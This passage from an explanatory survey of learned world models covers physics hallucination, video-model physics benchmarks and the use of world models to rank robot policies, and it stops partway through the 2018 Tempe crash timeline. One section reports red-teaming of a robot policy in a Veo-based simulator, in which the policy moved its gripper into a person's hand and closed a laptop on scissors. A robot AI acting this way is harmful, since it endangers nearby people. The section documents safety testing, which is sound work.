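They then collected 50 episodes for each new task in five different ways and trained the model further on each set. "Curiosity" in the table means that the model's own signs of hallucination guided the choice of actions. The rollout column compares each prediction with a crude baseline that repeats the last frame. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a planner performed using the model to choose actions, and acting at random scored 0.118.

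| Data added for the new tasks | Image accuracy | Rollout accuracy against repeating the last frame | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 dB | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 34.7 dB | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 dB | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.1 dB | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 dB | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 dB | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All five together | 37.9 dB | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

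Adding any new data, even from an agent that did nothing, roughly doubled the image score. But adding data from either an idle agent or one acting at random lowered the task score below that of the model with no new data. A recording of an idle robot shows what the room looks like but very little about what the robot can do in it.

The task scores warrant some caution because each comes from only 30 episodes, three per task. On the ten familiar tasks, the model with the combined data scored 0.308 and the model with human play alone scored 0.384, which suggests a good deal of noise. The planner also starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, so expert data may have helped by improving its first guesses as well as the model's predictions. That would also explain how the model with no new data scored 0.276 even though its predicted images were much worse than a frozen frame.

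### A walker on slippery ground

Hansen and Wang's tests mostly compare images. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the forces behind the motion. Kinematics describes motion by position, velocity and acceleration, while dynamics also accounts for the mass, friction and contact that produce it. The paper's hypothesis is that world models continue motion plausibly without accounting for those physical causes.

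They tested DreamerV3 on a simulated two-legged walker. According to TUM-AVS's *iKCE diagnostic*, the page that holds the trained models, this version works only on readings from the walker's body and draws no images. For each rollout of T steps, the researchers computed the imagined kinematic-consistency error,

iKCE = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂_(t+1) − kin(x̂_t)‖², summed from t = 0 to T − 1.

Here x̂_t is the predicted height and vertical speed of the body at step t, and kin is a forecast that assumes the body keeps its current speed for the next 25 milliseconds. A footfall changes the speed abruptly, so real walking should produce some error. A model that continued every motion at constant speed would score exactly zero, so a low score isn't a sign of good physics.

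Over 16 steps, the error for the walker was 0.000042 in MuJoCo, which served as the real physics in this experiment, and 0.0077 in DreamerV3's imagined rollouts, about 180 times as large. Over 64 steps, the ratio was about 30. Much of this gap may have little to do with forces, because each imagined rollout starts with a jolt of one or two steps, which the researchers attribute to encoding and decoding, and then runs smoothly. In MuJoCo, the error comes in separate spikes at footfalls, and their timing shifts with friction.

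Schäfer and colleagues' main evidence comes from running the walker at 13 friction levels, from a tenth of the normal value to 1.7 times normal. Near the bottom of this range, the trained walker slips, and its reward falls from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth. In MuJoCo, a tenfold drop in friction raised the error measure by about two thirds, but in the imagined rollouts, friction made no detectable difference. Noise in the joint readings did change the imagined motion, so the model was sensitive to some changes.

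DreamerV3 had trained only at normal friction, which could explain the earlier result, so the researchers trained another copy with a new friction level in every episode, drawn from the full range tested. On a log-log plot of error against friction, the slope for the imagined rollouts was still close to zero (−0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.123 to 0.076). In MuJoCo, the slope for the same policy was −0.114, and its interval excluded zero.

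This second comparison isn't decisive, because the interval for the difference between the two slopes includes zero. The model also received only five observations before each imagined rollout, covering an eighth of a second, or less than one cycle of the gait. These may not have contained enough information to distinguish a slippery floor from a normal one. So the study shows that imagined walking in this model doesn't respond to friction, but not whether the model had failed to learn about friction or had too little information to identify the floor.

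### Does more data solve the problem?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". Other experiments also suggest this, at least for actions. In *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), researchers trained the same model on two datasets, each with 200 expert demonstrations and 1,000 other episodes. In one dataset, the other episodes came from a robot policy early in its training, when its behavior was still varied. In the second, they came from the finished policy. The model trained with the early policy's data made more accurate predictions on both tasks and at every horizon. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions* (2026) reports that errors in following commands kept falling as the researchers added four kinds of data beyond expert demonstrations.

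However, these experiments can't answer the question for causes missing from the data. Hansen and Wang used simulated tasks, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested real robots, whose sensors are noisy and measure only part of the state. When a cause isn't recorded, more data of the same sort only increases the network's confidence in the wrong answer. For example, a million more stops by drivers who can feel a wet floor would reinforce the prediction that hard braking takes 7.3 m.

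If researchers told the drivers to brake hard on randomly chosen runs, the recordings would include the 51 m stops, and a model that sampled whole stops would reproduce them at the right rate. The model still couldn't tell which floor was wet without another sensor or a test tap on the brakes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly argues that more passive video widens coverage but leaves hidden states and physical causes undetermined, and that determining them takes interventions, such as known changes to a scene.

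The walker trained at many friction levels is harder to explain by coverage, because its training data included slippery floors. Schäfer and colleagues propose two follow-up tests. One gives the model up to 64 observed steps before it starts to imagine, and the other gives it the friction value directly. If either makes the imagined gait respond to friction, the model lacked information at the start of the rollout. If neither does, the problem is probably how the network represents motion. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, by Röder, Benad and colleagues, offers some support for blaming the representation. DreamerV3 struggles when physical conditions change, and adding a network that aligns the representation with the dynamics improved its performance in unfamiliar conditions, with only about 4% more parameters.

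Nam and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Nobody can record every combination, since even ten variables with ten levels each have ten billion. They argue that full coverage is also unnecessary if a model learns separate mechanisms and can recombine them. For example, how an arm moves through empty air doesn't depend on where the block is. To test this without the complication of vision, they gave some models the true positions of everything as numbers. Planning with these models worked as well as before or better on new tasks in free space, but prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand on new tasks that involved contact. The result of a push depends jointly on the block's position, its angle and the point of contact, so a model can't easily work it out from pushes that varied only one of these at a time.

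## How well do video world models follow physics?

Commercial video generators learn from far broader footage than Hansen and Wang's model did, and that footage often shows things falling, rolling, spilling and colliding. If hallucination comes mostly from gaps in the training data, these models should be good at everyday physics. Most of them take a starting image and a written description of what happens next, and the description serves as the action.

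*Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, by Motamed, Culp and colleagues, describes the debate over whether training a model to predict video teaches it physics. Supporters argue that a model can't predict the next frame well unless it learns how objects move, fall and mix, much as language models learned syntax by predicting the next word. Sceptics reply that a model that only observes can't tell causes from correlations, and that copying common patterns is enough to make a video look real.

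Kang, Yue and colleagues ran an early controlled test in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained video models on two-dimensional simulations of moving and colliding objects, so they knew the exact law behind every video. The models predicted new cases almost perfectly within the range of speeds and sizes seen in training, but they failed outside it, and larger models and datasets didn't fix this. The models imitated the most similar training case instead of extrapolating the law. Colour most influenced which case they imitated, followed by size, speed and shape. More varied training data did improve predictions for new combinations of familiar elements, and Motamed and colleagues cite the paper as a sign that enough data might teach a model physical laws.

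### Comparing generated videos with filmed experiments

For their Physics-IQ benchmark, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They filmed each one twice from three angles. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that clip, and generates the next five seconds. Most models also receive a description that doesn't reveal the outcome.

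Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much things move in the real and generated videos, and the fourth compares pixels. The simplest motion measure divides the area where both videos show motion by the area where either does. Two real takes of the same experiment overlap by only 68% on this measure, because dominoes and liquids never move in exactly the same way twice. The researchers therefore scaled the overall score so that a second real take would get 100.

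VideoPoet, which was given several frames, scored highest at 29.5. The best model given only one image, Runway Gen 3, scored 22.8. Sora scored lowest at 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When a vision-language model tried to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, where guessing would give 50%. Sora lost some points for cutting to new shots when the prompt asked for a fixed camera. Across the eight versions tested, realism and physics scores had no significant correlation, but eight is too few to rule one out.

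These models date from 2023 and 2024. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models and also found problems in the benchmark. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a ball rolling towards a rubber duck without indicating the ball's speed, and a model that made the ball stop early lost points. After the researchers fixed these problems and changed the scoring, Grok Imagine Video came first with a score of 34.8, and Wan 2.2, which led under the original rules, dropped to third.

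Scores can also change under the same model name. On the original test, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 and 13.5 in December, then averaged 12.7 the following April. Better prompts raised the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement.

### Checking particular laws

A reference video shows only one correct outcome, so a plausible alternative can lose points. Other benchmarks avoid this by checking whether a video obeys a stated rule. *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,050 prompts, each with a checklist. Human raters decided whether each video showed the right objects and event, and whether it showed the physical effects that should follow. The best of 12 models, Pika 2.0, passed both checks on 26.2% of prompts. It got the objects and event right on only 52.1%, so many of its failures were not due to physics alone.

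The models had particular trouble with sudden changes. In one video, a glass fell from a table and stayed whole. In a smaller test with paired prompts, models succeeded on 22.1% of abrupt events and 42.1% of gentler versions. Gu and colleagues also asked for impossible events, such as wine in a glass with reversed gravity, and no model passed more than 4.2% of these prompts. They conclude that the models imitate their training data. That may be right, but a model that had learned real gravity well could also fail to reverse it on request.

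Newer models do better on questions of this kind. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 scored 0.69 on physics and Veo 3 scored 0.68, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects. However, the test relies on an AI model to answer the questions. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI judge, GPT-5.5, was right on 88.4% of questions about objects but only 64.6% of questions about physics.

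Gao and colleagues instead track objects in the video and measure them. They choose relationships that hold whatever the scale of the picture. For example, if someone throws a ball at angle θ and it lands at its starting height, its peak height H and range R satisfy

H/R = [v² sin²θ / (2g)] / [v² sin(2θ) / g] = tan(θ)/4.

For a projectile launched at 45 degrees, the ratio of peak height to horizontal range is 1/4 at any launch speed and any strength of gravity, so a tester can measure both distances in pixels. For most measurements, the score falls gradually as the error grows. In one pendulum task, a 20% error receives half the maximum score.

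The benchmark has 40 tasks, from pendulums to magnets and melting ice. Physics counts for 85% of the overall score, and the other 15% depends on whether the video is coherent and shows what the test needs. Videos that do poorly on that 15% get no credit for physics. Seedance 2.5 led the eight models with 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.9, but scores varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Best model's score | Average of eight models |
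|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Charged balls pushing each other apart | 98.3 | 35.2 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 33.7 |
| Free fall | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| Collision of equal masses | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| Melting ice that contains a stone | 15.0 | 3.5 |

The failure on free fall is surprising because falling objects are common in video. All the free-fall videos passed the coherence check, which alone can contribute up to 15 points. The balls fell, but not four times as far in twice the time, as free fall requires. The high scores for connected vessels may partly reflect an easier test, because a tester can read the water levels from a nearly still scene.

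Collisions also require a model to carry speed and direction from one event into the next. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse when the result of one physical law became the starting point for another. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

### Changing one detail

A planner uses a world model to compare actions, so it needs predictions that differ when the actions do. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 319 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair start from the same real image of a road or a robot arm and leave out the result, but they differ in one physical detail. For example, a car might crawl forward gently in one and launch at full power in the other.

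An AI judge checks whether the two actions look different, whether the motions diverge as physics predicts, whether the backgrounds match and whether the outcomes differ in the right direction. The paired score is the average of the pass rates on these four checks. The judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Grok Imagine had the highest paired score of the nine models, at 51.7%, and the four open-source models averaged 27.8%. These scores are somewhat generous, because a model can pass the background check even if its videos don't reflect the changed detail. Grok Imagine passed the outcome check 45.1% of the time.

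Judging videos one at a time misses many physics errors. A video of gentle braking and a video of hard braking can each look fine, even if the car wrongly stops in the same place in both. HunyuanVideo-1.5 passed the physics check on 64.4% of single videos but only 12.2% of pairs.

The models handled changes in force best, with correct outcomes in 40.4% of pairs, compared with 14.2% for surface friction and 7.4% for an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how visible a change is, since harder acceleration produces obvious motion while a heavy block and a light one can look identical. This fits the imagined walker that didn't respond to friction. But visibility doesn't explain everything, because the models got only 15.5% of pairs right for changes to obstacles, and a traffic cone in the road is easy to see.

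### Repeating the same scene

In *What-If World*, each model makes only one video per prompt, so some differences within a pair may be due to chance. A single video also can't show whether a model produces an outcome as often as it should. In the braking example, a model had to produce the 51 m stop in 2% of its rollouts.

*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) has 50 scenes. The researchers generated 50 videos of each scene from the same image and prompt. Half of the scenes, such as a coin toss or a spinning wheel, have known odds. For the rest, such as flipping a bottle, the researchers could list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

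For scenes with known odds, the benchmark measures the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's frequencies and the true probabilities. If a model's fair coin lands heads in 70% of videos, the distance is 20 points out of 100. The eleven models averaged 31.2, which means about 31% of their videos would need a different outcome to match the odds. Perfect models would still average about 8.3 because the samples are small. Cosmos 3 Super had the lowest distance, 20.5, but a fifth of its scenes didn't count because too few of its videos had a readable outcome. In the other half of the benchmark, models produced between 42% and 72% of the possible outcomes on average.

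*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of error with six models and nine scenes. In the most extreme case, the die landed on the same face in every video of a die roll that Veo 3.1 generated. Any one of those videos could have passed a test of physical plausibility.

Pu and colleagues also tried to correct how often each outcome appeared, first by naming the desired outcome in the prompt. Four models produced it only 38–58% of the time. They then retrained Wan2.2 on videos of falling pencils, changing the share that fell left. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and one already leaning left should always fall left. With 20% left falls in training, the leaning pencil fell left only half the time. With 80%, it always fell left, but so did the upright pencil in about 98% of videos. With an even mixture, the leaning pencil still fell the wrong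 way in about a fifth of videos. The model had learned how often pencils fell left in training, but its videos didn't depend enough on which way the pencil leaned.

### Does scale teach physics?

A physics engine doesn't have this problem with laws written into it. It applies the same equation to a blue ball and a red one, and reversing gravity means changing the sign of one number. To check their measurements, Gao and colleagues scored simple animations computed from the relevant equations, which averaged 97.5 for physics. This shows that the tests can be passed, though the score isn't directly comparable with Seedance's 57.8, which also includes the coherence score.

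However, somebody had to supply the rule for each of those animations. A rigid-body engine can't show ice melting until somebody adds heat and a change of phase. Seedance attempted all 40 tasks without a separate program for each, and it did very well on a few that most robot simulators leave out. The best argument for broad video data is that it can cover phenomena that no team of engineers would have time to list.

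There are also signs of progress. On the original Physics-IQ score, the best result from a single starting image rose from 22.8 for Runway Gen 3 to 35.4 for Wan 2.2, and Sora 2 scored 42.8 in its one early run. *PhysRVG* (2026) reports that a video model could generalise pendulum behaviour beyond the simple pendulums in its training data, but supports this only with example videos.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of scale, because commercial models differ in design, data and training as well as size. Additional training can also improve a model's performance on one phenomenon and worsen it on another. VBVR-Wan2.2, a variant of Wan2.2 with additional training, scored 96 on Gao and colleagues' reflection task, where Wan2.2 scored 0, but it scored 0 on bouncing balls, where Wan2.2 scored 86. Their overall averages were almost the same.

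Supporters of scale could blame the poor free-fall results on the training footage. Films contain slow motion and staged effects, and Gu and colleagues found that strong models often make objects float or descend too smoothly. If the footage is the cause, more ordinary real-time video might help. It would help less with friction and mass, which Thorpe and colleagues argue passive video may never reveal. A physics engine can't work out an object's mass from a picture either, but a person can enter the value directly.

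So far, video models trained on broad data can show a wider range of phenomena than any one physics engine, but they don't reliably follow even familiar laws. The two controlled training experiments, with simulated collisions and falling pencils, suggest that a model can reproduce the patterns in its data without learning the rule behind them. Neither experiment used data comparable to a commercial model's, so a model trained on such data might still learn the rule.

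## What happens when predictions are compared with real robots?

Engineers who build robots need to know which of several policies works best and how often each one fails; they seldom need a video model to get free fall exactly right. One way to check whether a world model can predict these results is to run every policy both in the model and on the real robot, from the same starting scenes, and compare the success rates. If the two agree for enough policies, engineers can test the next policy in the model and skip some of the hardware runs. That could save a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 hours of human labour for 2,500 test runs of OpenVLA, a widely used robot policy.

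### Two measures of agreement

Most of these studies report two numbers. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the points come to a straight line when someone plots predicted success rates against real ones. If x_i is the real rate of policy i, y_i the predicted rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²).

A value of 1 means that all the points lie on a rising line.

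The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures ranking mistakes. When the model puts two policies in the wrong order, the size of the mistake is the gap between their real success rates. Each policy counts only its largest mistake, and the MMRV is the average over all n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |x_i − x_j| · V_ij,

where V_ij is 1 if the model orders policies i and j wrongly and 0 otherwise. *WorldEval* (2025), an early comparison of a video model with over 1,000 real trials, credits the definition to SIMPLER, a hand-built evaluator.

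Here is an invented example with three policies and two evaluators:

| | Real robot | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 50% | 78% |
| Policy B | 60% | 30% | 52% |
| Policy C | 50% | 20% | 58% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.067 |

Evaluator Y ranks B and C in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 points. B and C therefore count 0.10 each and A counts 0, so the average is 0.067. Evaluator X gets a perfect score on both measures even though all its predictions are 30 points too low, while Y's are off by at most 8 points. X is better for choosing a policy, but Y is better for deciding whether policy A is reliable enough to use.

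Three policies are also too few to prove much, since a random guess ranks them correctly one time in six.

### Hand-built and scanned test scenes

SIMPLER (2024) tested policies trained only on real robots in simulated scenes tuned to match the starting conditions of real tests. The policies choose actions from camera images, so the scenes have to look realistic as well as move realistically. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, warns that closing the visual gap between simulation and reality can take experts months.

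*PolaRiS* (2025) uses scans to reduce the work of building a simulated scene, though someone still has to set up the objects by hand. A user scans a real room, the robot and the objects, and software turns the scans into Gaussian splats, which are clouds of small coloured blobs that reproduce the scene from any angle. *PolaRiS* is one of the mixed systems, taking shape and appearance from data and leaving motion to a conventional simulator.

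World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real* (2026) describes a similar commercial system. The company tested it by having a two-armed robot pass a cube from one hand to the other. It ran 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials for each checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training). Half of the real trials used familiar cube positions and half used new ones. Checkpoints that did better in simulation also did better on the robot, and they failed at similar cube positions in both. With 50 trials for each kind of position, a measured success rate of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 points, so even the real trials can't reliably rank checkpoints whose success rates differ by less than that.

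### Google DeepMind's Veo study

The Gemini Robotics Team replaced the physics engine with a video model. It fine-tuned Veo 2, a general video generator, on recordings of robots at work. The model takes the current images from four cameras and a sequence of planned arm positions, and predicts the images that follow. The policy under test uses the predicted images to choose its next movements, so the test is closed loop.

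The team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The 80 combinations of scene and instruction included misspelt and Spanish requests. People watched each eight-second rollout and marked it as a success or a failure. The whole study, including the tests below, used more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose almost linearly with the real rates but were lower.

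The team then edited the starting images to create unfamiliar scenes, and rebuilt those scenes with real objects to check the predictions. For the strongest policy, the model predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar target object most. Tests on the real robot confirmed this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, though these figures are based on only four kinds of change. The videos also helped explain some failures. For example, when the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana.

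Edited images also let the team search for dangerous behaviour, known as red teaming, without endangering anyone. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked that each scene contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, and that the safe choice depended on both the image and the words. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the policy moved the gripper into contact with a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid with scissors still inside. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when the team rebuilt these scenes with props.

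These hits are confirmed, but the paper doesn't report their rate. It also doesn't count scenes where the model showed safe behaviour but the real robot did something unsafe, so the number of missed hazards is unknown. In both examples, the danger comes mainly from where the arm goes, which video models predict better than what happens to an object after contact.

The team acknowledges contact is a weak point, especially with small objects. In one rollout, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. The team expects more varied recordings of contact to help. Generating rollouts of a minute or more that stay consistent across all four cameras is an unsolved problem, and people still have to do the scoring.

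### Missed grasps that look like successes

A predicted success rate can be about right even if many individual predictions are wrong. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared predictions with recordings one attempt at a time. The recordings show two kinds of robot, and people using their own hands, picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Seven learned world models received the first image and the recorded actions and predicted the rest of the video. The actions stayed fixed, so this was an open-loop test. Most test episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts, and about 40% of the attempts fail. The failures matter because a model that always predicted success would do well on recordings of experts.

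In the paper's main example, a real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the predicted video shows a successful grasp. Predictions can also show a failure where the real robot succeeded. In one, a drawer stays open that the real robot closed. An AI judge checked the predicted outcomes against statements that were true of the real video. GE-Sim 2.0 was the best model on one of the robots, the AgiBot G2, scoring 72.5 out of 100 for outcomes in the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over whole episodes. The other four models tested on that robot scored between 51 and 56 for the first 30 seconds and between 33 and 42 over whole episodes.

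All the models followed arms or hands better than objects. On a 100-point scale for matching the real positions in the first 30 seconds, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. The arm is easier to follow because the recorded actions largely determine where it goes, while the object's path depends on whether and how the gripper touches it.

Predicting arm motion more accurately doesn't guarantee more accurate predictions of outcomes either. In a separate set of episodes where an autonomous policy controlled the robot, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 78.7 for matching the real positions, much higher than IRASim's 51.6. For outcomes, it scored 57.0 and IRASim scored 62.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

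### Why one study finds pessimism and another false success

The Veo results were too pessimistic, while *WorldOracle* warns of failures that look like successes. Both can be true of the same model. Suppose a policy's real success rate is p. The model turns a share f of real successes into failures and a share s of real failures into successes. The predicted success rate is then

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)s.

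If f = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the model shows half of all failures as successes. It predicts 77% success for a policy that really succeeds 90% of the time, which looks pessimistic, and 68% for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, which looks optimistic. The formula simplifies to q = 0.5 + 0.3p, a straight line, so the model would have a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0 despite these errors. Neither study's headline scores separate f from s.

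In practice f and s also vary with the policy. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) showed this in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, using the hand-built simulator LIBERO as the reference. They trained their video model partly on LIBERO recordings of the OpenVLA policy, then tested it on that policy and on versions with random noise added to the actions.

| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the learned model |
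|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "Spatial" tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, "Object" tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, "Goal" tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, "Long" tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| More noise, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Heavy noise, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The learned model underestimated the familiar policy's success rate and overestimated those of the noisy ones. The researchers report that it preserved rankings, and it did so among the four task sets and among the three noise levels. But averaged over the four task sets, OpenVLA succeeded about 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the learned model, while the slightly noisy version succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the learned model. The learned model failed to distinguish a fairly good policy from a nearly useless one. The standard error on the 50% is 15 points, so the reversed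 ranking may be due to chance.

GPT-4o judged which rollouts had succeeded. It recognised about 95% of successes in real LIBERO videos and rarely mistook a failure for a success. If it was as accurate on generated videos, most of the errors came from the videos themselves. The researchers explain the results for the noisy policies by saying that the model tends to hallucinate success when the actions are unlike its training data.

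The test method may matter as well. In a closed-loop test, one badly drawn object can cause the policy to choose a wrong action and ruin an attempt that would have worked, which would make the results pessimistic. Recorded actions don't change in response to such errors. But closed-loop results can also be optimistic. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), three tasks were easier for three policies in both learned models than on the real robot, though the comparison had only five real trials for each policy and task.

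Training on more recordings of failure may not be enough to solve the problem. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that current designs struggle to capture what actions cause even when the data contains extra failures. Duan and colleagues included such recordings in their own training data, where about 20% of the attempts were failed or clumsy.

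*WorldGym*, a later version of the Stanford-led project by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, reports high correlations between its model's predictions and results on real robots. It also reports that the model ranked policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints in the same order as the real tests, although realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate. Other models have been less accurate, however. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* compared five world models by running three policies on WorldGym's 17 tasks. In one setting, some of them ranked a policy called Octo above OpenVLA, but OpenVLA did better on real robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* cautions that a model that agrees with real robots on familiar checkpoints may not do so for a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model.

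### Comparing the two kinds directly

The closest comparison of the two kinds as evaluators comes from Runway, a company that makes video models. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies in Runway's learned world model and asked people to rate 1,450 rollouts. They compared the ratings with real results from RoboArena, a shared benchmark for robot policies. The correlation was 0.95 and the MMRV was 0.033. MMRV is an average, although they describe this result as a negligible worst-case error. With eight policies, an MMRV of 0.033 could come from ranking a single pair in the wrong order when their real scores differ by 13 points. However, they add that the swaps involved policies of similar quality.

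For the policies that *PolaRiS* had also tested, Runway's model reached a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.98 for *PolaRiS*, and neither misranked any policy. With so few policies, a difference of 0.006 doesn't favour either approach. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a similar correlation, 0.989, between another learned model and RoboArena's results for eight policies. So both learned and hand-built models can rank current policies on tabletop tasks very well. Chen and colleagues make no claim about absolute success rates.

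Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, compared training a robot policy in a hand-built simulator with training it in a learned world model. They started with one policy, improved it by trial and error in either SIMPLER (hand-built) or WorldGym's learned model, and then tested the resulting policies on a real robot with 50 trials per task.

| Real success rate | Before | After training in SIMPLER | After training in the learned model |
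|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The policy trained in the learned model did better on three of the four tasks, even though only the SIMPLER policy had practised on copies of these exact tasks. But the two runs also used different rewards. In SIMPLER, the starting policy so rarely finished a task that the researchers had to give credit for partial progress, while the learned model's run used an AI judge that marked only success or failure. So the table doesn't show whether SIMPLER's physics, images or rewards held the policy back. Sharma and colleagues also replayed one set of drawer-opening actions in both simulators. The learned model looked closer to the real robot than SIMPLER did, but only after further training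 on about 100 real runs of each task.

None of these studies runs both kinds of evaluator on the same policies, scenes and real trials and counts false successes and false failures separately, so we have to compare errors across studies that used different robots and tasks. Hand-built evaluators make errors because their images look wrong to the policy, they simplify contact, and materials such as cloth and liquid are hard to simulate. But they keep a list of objects, so a piece of fruit doesn't vanish from the table or appear in an empty gripper. Learned evaluators produce convincing images and follow the arm well, but objects can vanish or appear in their predictions, which also get worse as a rollout continues.

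### Which video scores predict a useful evaluator?

Using a video model would save little if checking each new one took thousands of hardware trials, so researchers would prefer a score that software can compute from the videos. Ma and colleagues looked for such a score in a competition with more than 100 teams. They joined 324,000 short rollout segments into long episodes, and people scored each episode from 0 to 3. Episodes that predicted the real outcome got 2 or 3, and the rest got 0 or 1. Within each group, episodes with cleaner video got the higher score.

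The best predictor of this human score was whether objects kept their appearance from frame to frame, with a correlation of 0.88, followed by plausible perspective at 0.86. A stable background had a correlation of −0.45 and stable pixel textures −0.42, because a frozen video scores well on both even though it doesn't respond to any action. An AI judge's rating of physical contact had only a weak correlation, at −0.11. The visual scores did well partly because the human score also rewards clean video.

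Ma and colleagues later rely on one of the misleading scores. They recommend adding general videos of physical events to the robot recordings used for training because this raised the average of seven scores from 0.565 to 0.614. Most of that gain came from the score for stable textures, which rose from 0.319 to 0.626. The average of the other six scores fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612.

Their test of how to feed actions into a model is more convincing. When they drew the commanded motion as a map aligned with the image's pixels, the model scored 0.353 for accuracy in following the arm's path, compared with 0.158 for a version with no action input. GE-Sim 2.0, the best model on the robots in *WorldOracle*, also uses such maps.

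A score that works on one robot may fail on another. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five video models as sources of training data for robots and found that invented and vanishing objects distinguished the models best. But Cosmos Predict2 had the fewest such errors on recordings of a humanoid robot and the most on recordings of a two-armed kitchen robot. Automatic judges of task success were also unreliable, and the best one agreed with people on 74.4% of videos. Some of the others were biased towards success and some towards failure, and combining them didn't cancel the biases. A judge that Ma and colleagues trained specifically for the job did better, giving the same score as people on 87.8% of videos.

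Khose and colleagues also checked whether fewer hallucinations lead to better robot policies. In LIBERO, a policy based on Cosmos Predict2 succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% for one based on its successor, Predict2.5. Predict2 had also done better on the humanoid recordings, but Predict2.5 had done slightly better on the kitchen recordings.

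## What has driving shown about each kind?

A self-driving car uses an onboard world model to predict where everyone else on the road will go. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. For about four seconds after detecting her, the car had predicted no conflict.

### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. An operator supervised it from behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). "Other" was the system's label for an unknown object.

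| Time before impact | What the system classified the woman as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 s | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
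| 1.5 s | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
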